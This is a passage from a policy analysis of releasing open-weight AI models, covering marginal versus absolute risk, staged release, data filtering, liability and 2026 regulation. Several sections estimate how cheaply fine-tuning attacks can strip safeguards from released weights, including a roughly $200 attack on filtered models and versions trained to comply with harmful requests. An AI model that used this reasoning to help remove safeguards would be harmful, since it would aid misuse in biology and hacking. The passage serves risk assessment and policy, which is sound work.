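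The decision to release gpt-oss relied largely on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. If people can already download an equally dangerous model for free, withholding a new one makes nobody safer and deprives honest users of it.

The estimate depends on a fair comparison, but the OpenAI team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The gap between gpt-oss and the other models was therefore probably smaller than it looked, which makes the conclusion more cautious. However, the team may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because it used limited training data and simple tools, and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

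The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model. But OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so an ability is less available in a closed model than in an open one.

Small marginal increases in risk can also add up to a large one, and better measurement can't prevent this. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of hazardous ability, with a margin of error of four points. If each new release scores three points more than the last, each developer can truthfully report no clear increase, yet after ten releases the best score is 70%. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

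Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's approach a moving target and criticise the company for applying its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The American company Thinking Machines used a similar method in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, versions trained to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking than existing open-weight models. The company calls such a finding important but not sufficient, and it considered whether the models might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. But the baseline for its comparison included everything other developers had released since gpt-oss.

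An absolute limit would stop this drift, but once one developer has crossed it, everyone else who respects it gives up the benefits of release without making the public much safer. A sensible rule would probably use marginal risk to decide ordinary cases and also set an absolute limit that no series of small increases may exceed.

### Safeguards as a way to buy time

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be useful if it lasts until other defences are ready. How strong it has to be at release depends on how quickly attacks get cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, keeping it above a budget B for t years requires a starting cost of

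C = B · rᵗ

The strongest published result for filtering gives a low starting point. O'Brien and colleagues' main attack on their filtered models took 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $200 of computing. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.4 times a year, and that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level about threefold each year. Together, these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. To keep an attack above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would need to start at:

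| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Cost needed today | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | $27,000 | 140 |
| 4.2 times | 74 times | $740,000 | 3,700 |

The $200 figure is uncertain. The filtered models withstood that attack, so full recovery might cost more. But Rosati and colleagues' attack on one of the same models reached its target in only 126 steps, although it may have improved little besides the model's test-taking. Someone could also find a better attack at any time, which would lower the cost suddenly rather than gradually.

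The faster rate may be too high for an attack on a particular file, because it includes improvements in model design and pretraining, and an attacker who fine-tunes a finished model can use only some of them. The rate fits better when the attacker trains a replacement. The price of running a model of a given ability has been falling even faster, but that price is not the cost of fine-tuning.

### Whether larger models cost more to attack

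The $200 figure is for a model with about 7 billion weights, and the models that cause most concern are far larger. Suppose the cost of an attack is proportional to the number of weights raised to a power k. A model with 700 billion weights is 100 times larger, so k would have to be about 1.1 for the attack to cost $27,000, and about 1.8 for it to cost $740,000.

If the attacker needs the same number of steps at every size, k is about 1, because the cost of each step is proportional to the number of weights. The attack on the larger model would then cost $20,000 today. That cost would fall below $10,000 after two years at the slower rate, and after six months at the faster one. Many of the largest open-weight models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so training them would cost less than this estimate.

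The number of steps could rise or fall. Larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out more of what a filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi's results on small models hint at both possibilities. If compute is proportional to the amount of text times the number of weights, their results imply a k of about 0.9 for filtering alone and about 1.8 when they also suppressed the subject during training. But their largest model had only about a billion weights, and they measured recovery by error on medical text, so their results only weakly support a forecast about models hundreds of times larger.

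### Skill, and who pays

An attacker needs expertise as well as computing power. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Fine-tuning a very large model also takes engineering skill, and the need for that skill has probably protected such models more than the price of chips has. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, and an attacker can run an open-weight agent that won't refuse. Each improvement in agents therefore weakens this barrier, including for models already released.

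Because one group can share the altered weights with everyone, the safeguard also has to withstand the best-funded attacker, not just one with $10,000. To hold off the million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined for three years at the faster rate, a safeguard would have to cost $74 million to undo today. Many models can't have such a safeguard, because an attacker would never pay more than the cost of training a replacement. That cost is also falling, and at the same rate a model that costs $10 million to train now would cost about $135,000 to reproduce in three years.

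A computing bill of $10,000 might not deter many people from making biological weapons, because someone who can pay for a laboratory and produce a dangerous organism can probably afford it. The bill would matter more for harms that require only a computer.

Safeguards built with today's methods seem unable to last three years, but they might last a few months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do in that time.

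### Releasing in stages

A developer can gain the same few months more reliably by delaying the release of the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence in which trusted defenders first use a hosted version and the public then gets monitored access. Vetted users can fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and selected safety researchers can examine its internal activity. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports doing so.

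Casper and colleagues also recommend staged deployment because it lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its plans, but they list how to do it well as an open technical problem. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws, is a recent test of the idea. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after release.

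A two-week hold is long enough to run tests and fix some of the worst flaws, but many organisations take much longer to install a fix. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this hold with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

A developer can also let only approved people download the weights. Özcan and colleagues expect that this may become appropriate for some models in high-stakes fields. Approved users keep most of the benefits, but any one of them can leak the weights. Meta gave the first LLaMA weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

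### Withholding an ability

If only one ability is too dangerous to release, a developer can try to leave it out and publish the rest of the model. The main ways to do this are filtering the training data and confining the ability to weights that can be removed. Thinking Machines favours more research on both, because much dangerous biology consists of specific findings that a model has to learn from its training data. Anthropic has worked on removable weights with the research company AE Studio.

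Removing only some of the biology data from training doesn't seem to reduce a model's biology ability much. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way.

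A model trained on filtered data still needs the worst-case test, because an attacker can teach it the missing subject or supply the information in a prompt. Hacking may not be a separate ability that filtering can leave out.

### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whatever an attacker does to the weights. A person who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Özcan and colleagues want more rigorous DNA screening, along with stronger security for power grids and other critical infrastructure. Screening protects against misuse of any developer's models, including stolen ones. But it doesn't stop threats that don't require ordered DNA, and a customer who fails one company's check may find another company that doesn't screen.

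The equivalent defense against hacking is to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Capable models help with this, so several developers give defenders early access. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which gives defenders a rough deadline. But a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install the fix, and some equipment never gets one.

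These defences might also make it acceptable to release a model that would be too dangerous today, because most of the flaws it can find would be gone. Developers who rely on this argument should be able to show that the defences are already in place, not just planned.

### Liability

A government could instead make developers pay for harm that their models cause. Developers decide whether to release a model and know the most about it, so the prospect of a lawsuit would give them a reason to test thoroughly. Regulators wouldn't have to judge in advance which safeguards work.

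The developer has no control over what people do with the weights. If developers were liable for misuse, universities and small companies might stop publishing harmless models because they couldn't afford the insurance. Even with liability, the damages from a pandemic would exceed any company's assets, and courts may be unable to reach a foreign developer or an anonymous person who removes the safeguards. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for modified models as an open question.

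One compromise is a safe harbour, a rule that shields developers from liability if they meet stated conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one for open weights. Conditions such as a worst-case fine-tuning test and independent review would make the protection depend on evidence about the model. They would also favour companies that can afford such tests, unless the rule exempted weaker models.

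### The arguments over restricting release

More than 230 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July. The letter accepts that modified models are difficult to trace or reverse, but argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt themselves. Closed models can also fail or be stolen, and outsiders may not notice. If a few companies control the most capable systems, each becomes a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it.

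Another argument against restricting releases is that some developers would not comply. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the US government to make developing safer ones a national priority. If an American developer doesn't release its model, its users are left with someone else's, which may have had less testing.

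The case for restriction is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both choices available. Waiting delays honest users' access by some months, while a mistaken release could cause harm for years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that access for everyone will help defenders more than attackers. He fears that capable models could let people quickly weaponise dangerous viruses, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In a statement from July 2026, he opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says the testing would have to include China to be effective.

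The companies involved have commercial interests, though these don't settle the argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Many signatories of the letter sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open-weight models, and OpenAI also signed it.

Advocates of open and closed release agree on more than the headlines suggest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* found that the model's release lent credibility to both sides, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release instead of a choice between open and closed.

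*Responsibility follows control*, which favors openness, argues that people mostly disagree about how serious a risk must be to justify holding a model back. They also disagree about whether such limits would make anyone safer or just give the biggest AI companies more power.

### The November 2026 framework

The most detailed proposal for making these decisions comes partly from an open-weight developer. The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts models into three zones:

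| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone strips out the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend release and reassess |

To decide which zone a model belongs in, the developer considers where people might use it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society could absorb. Each danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't add controls after release. A model can move between zones as defences improve.

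The framework bases the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs lighter checks. This has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with o3, since filters and account checks may restrict access to the closed model's abilities. Under the framework, developers should also review cumulative trends periodically to limit the drift from many small increases.

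It leaves the final placement to overall judgement instead of a numerical test, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It is also voluntary.

### What current rules require

Many laws don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The EU's AI Act does distinguish them, exempting providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights.

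Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Tse and colleagues explain. This rule is easier to enforce against a company with a known address than against an anonymous uploader. Incident reporting is also limited, because developers can't see what happens on private machines. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified significant gaps in how the Act and its Code of Practice deal with open-weight models.

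In August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing before release. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the plan exempted open-weight models from US companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The plan therefore concentrated on models that a developer can still withdraw. That priority is defensible, since the closed models were more capable and testing them gives some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

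China hasn't settled its position either. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and that China's rules for generative AI emphasize development and security equally.

Any American licensing system would face the constitutional question of whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the answer unclear but recommends building in free-speech protections regardless. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei's preferred chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which affects who can train the next model but does nothing about weights that people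 have already downloaded.
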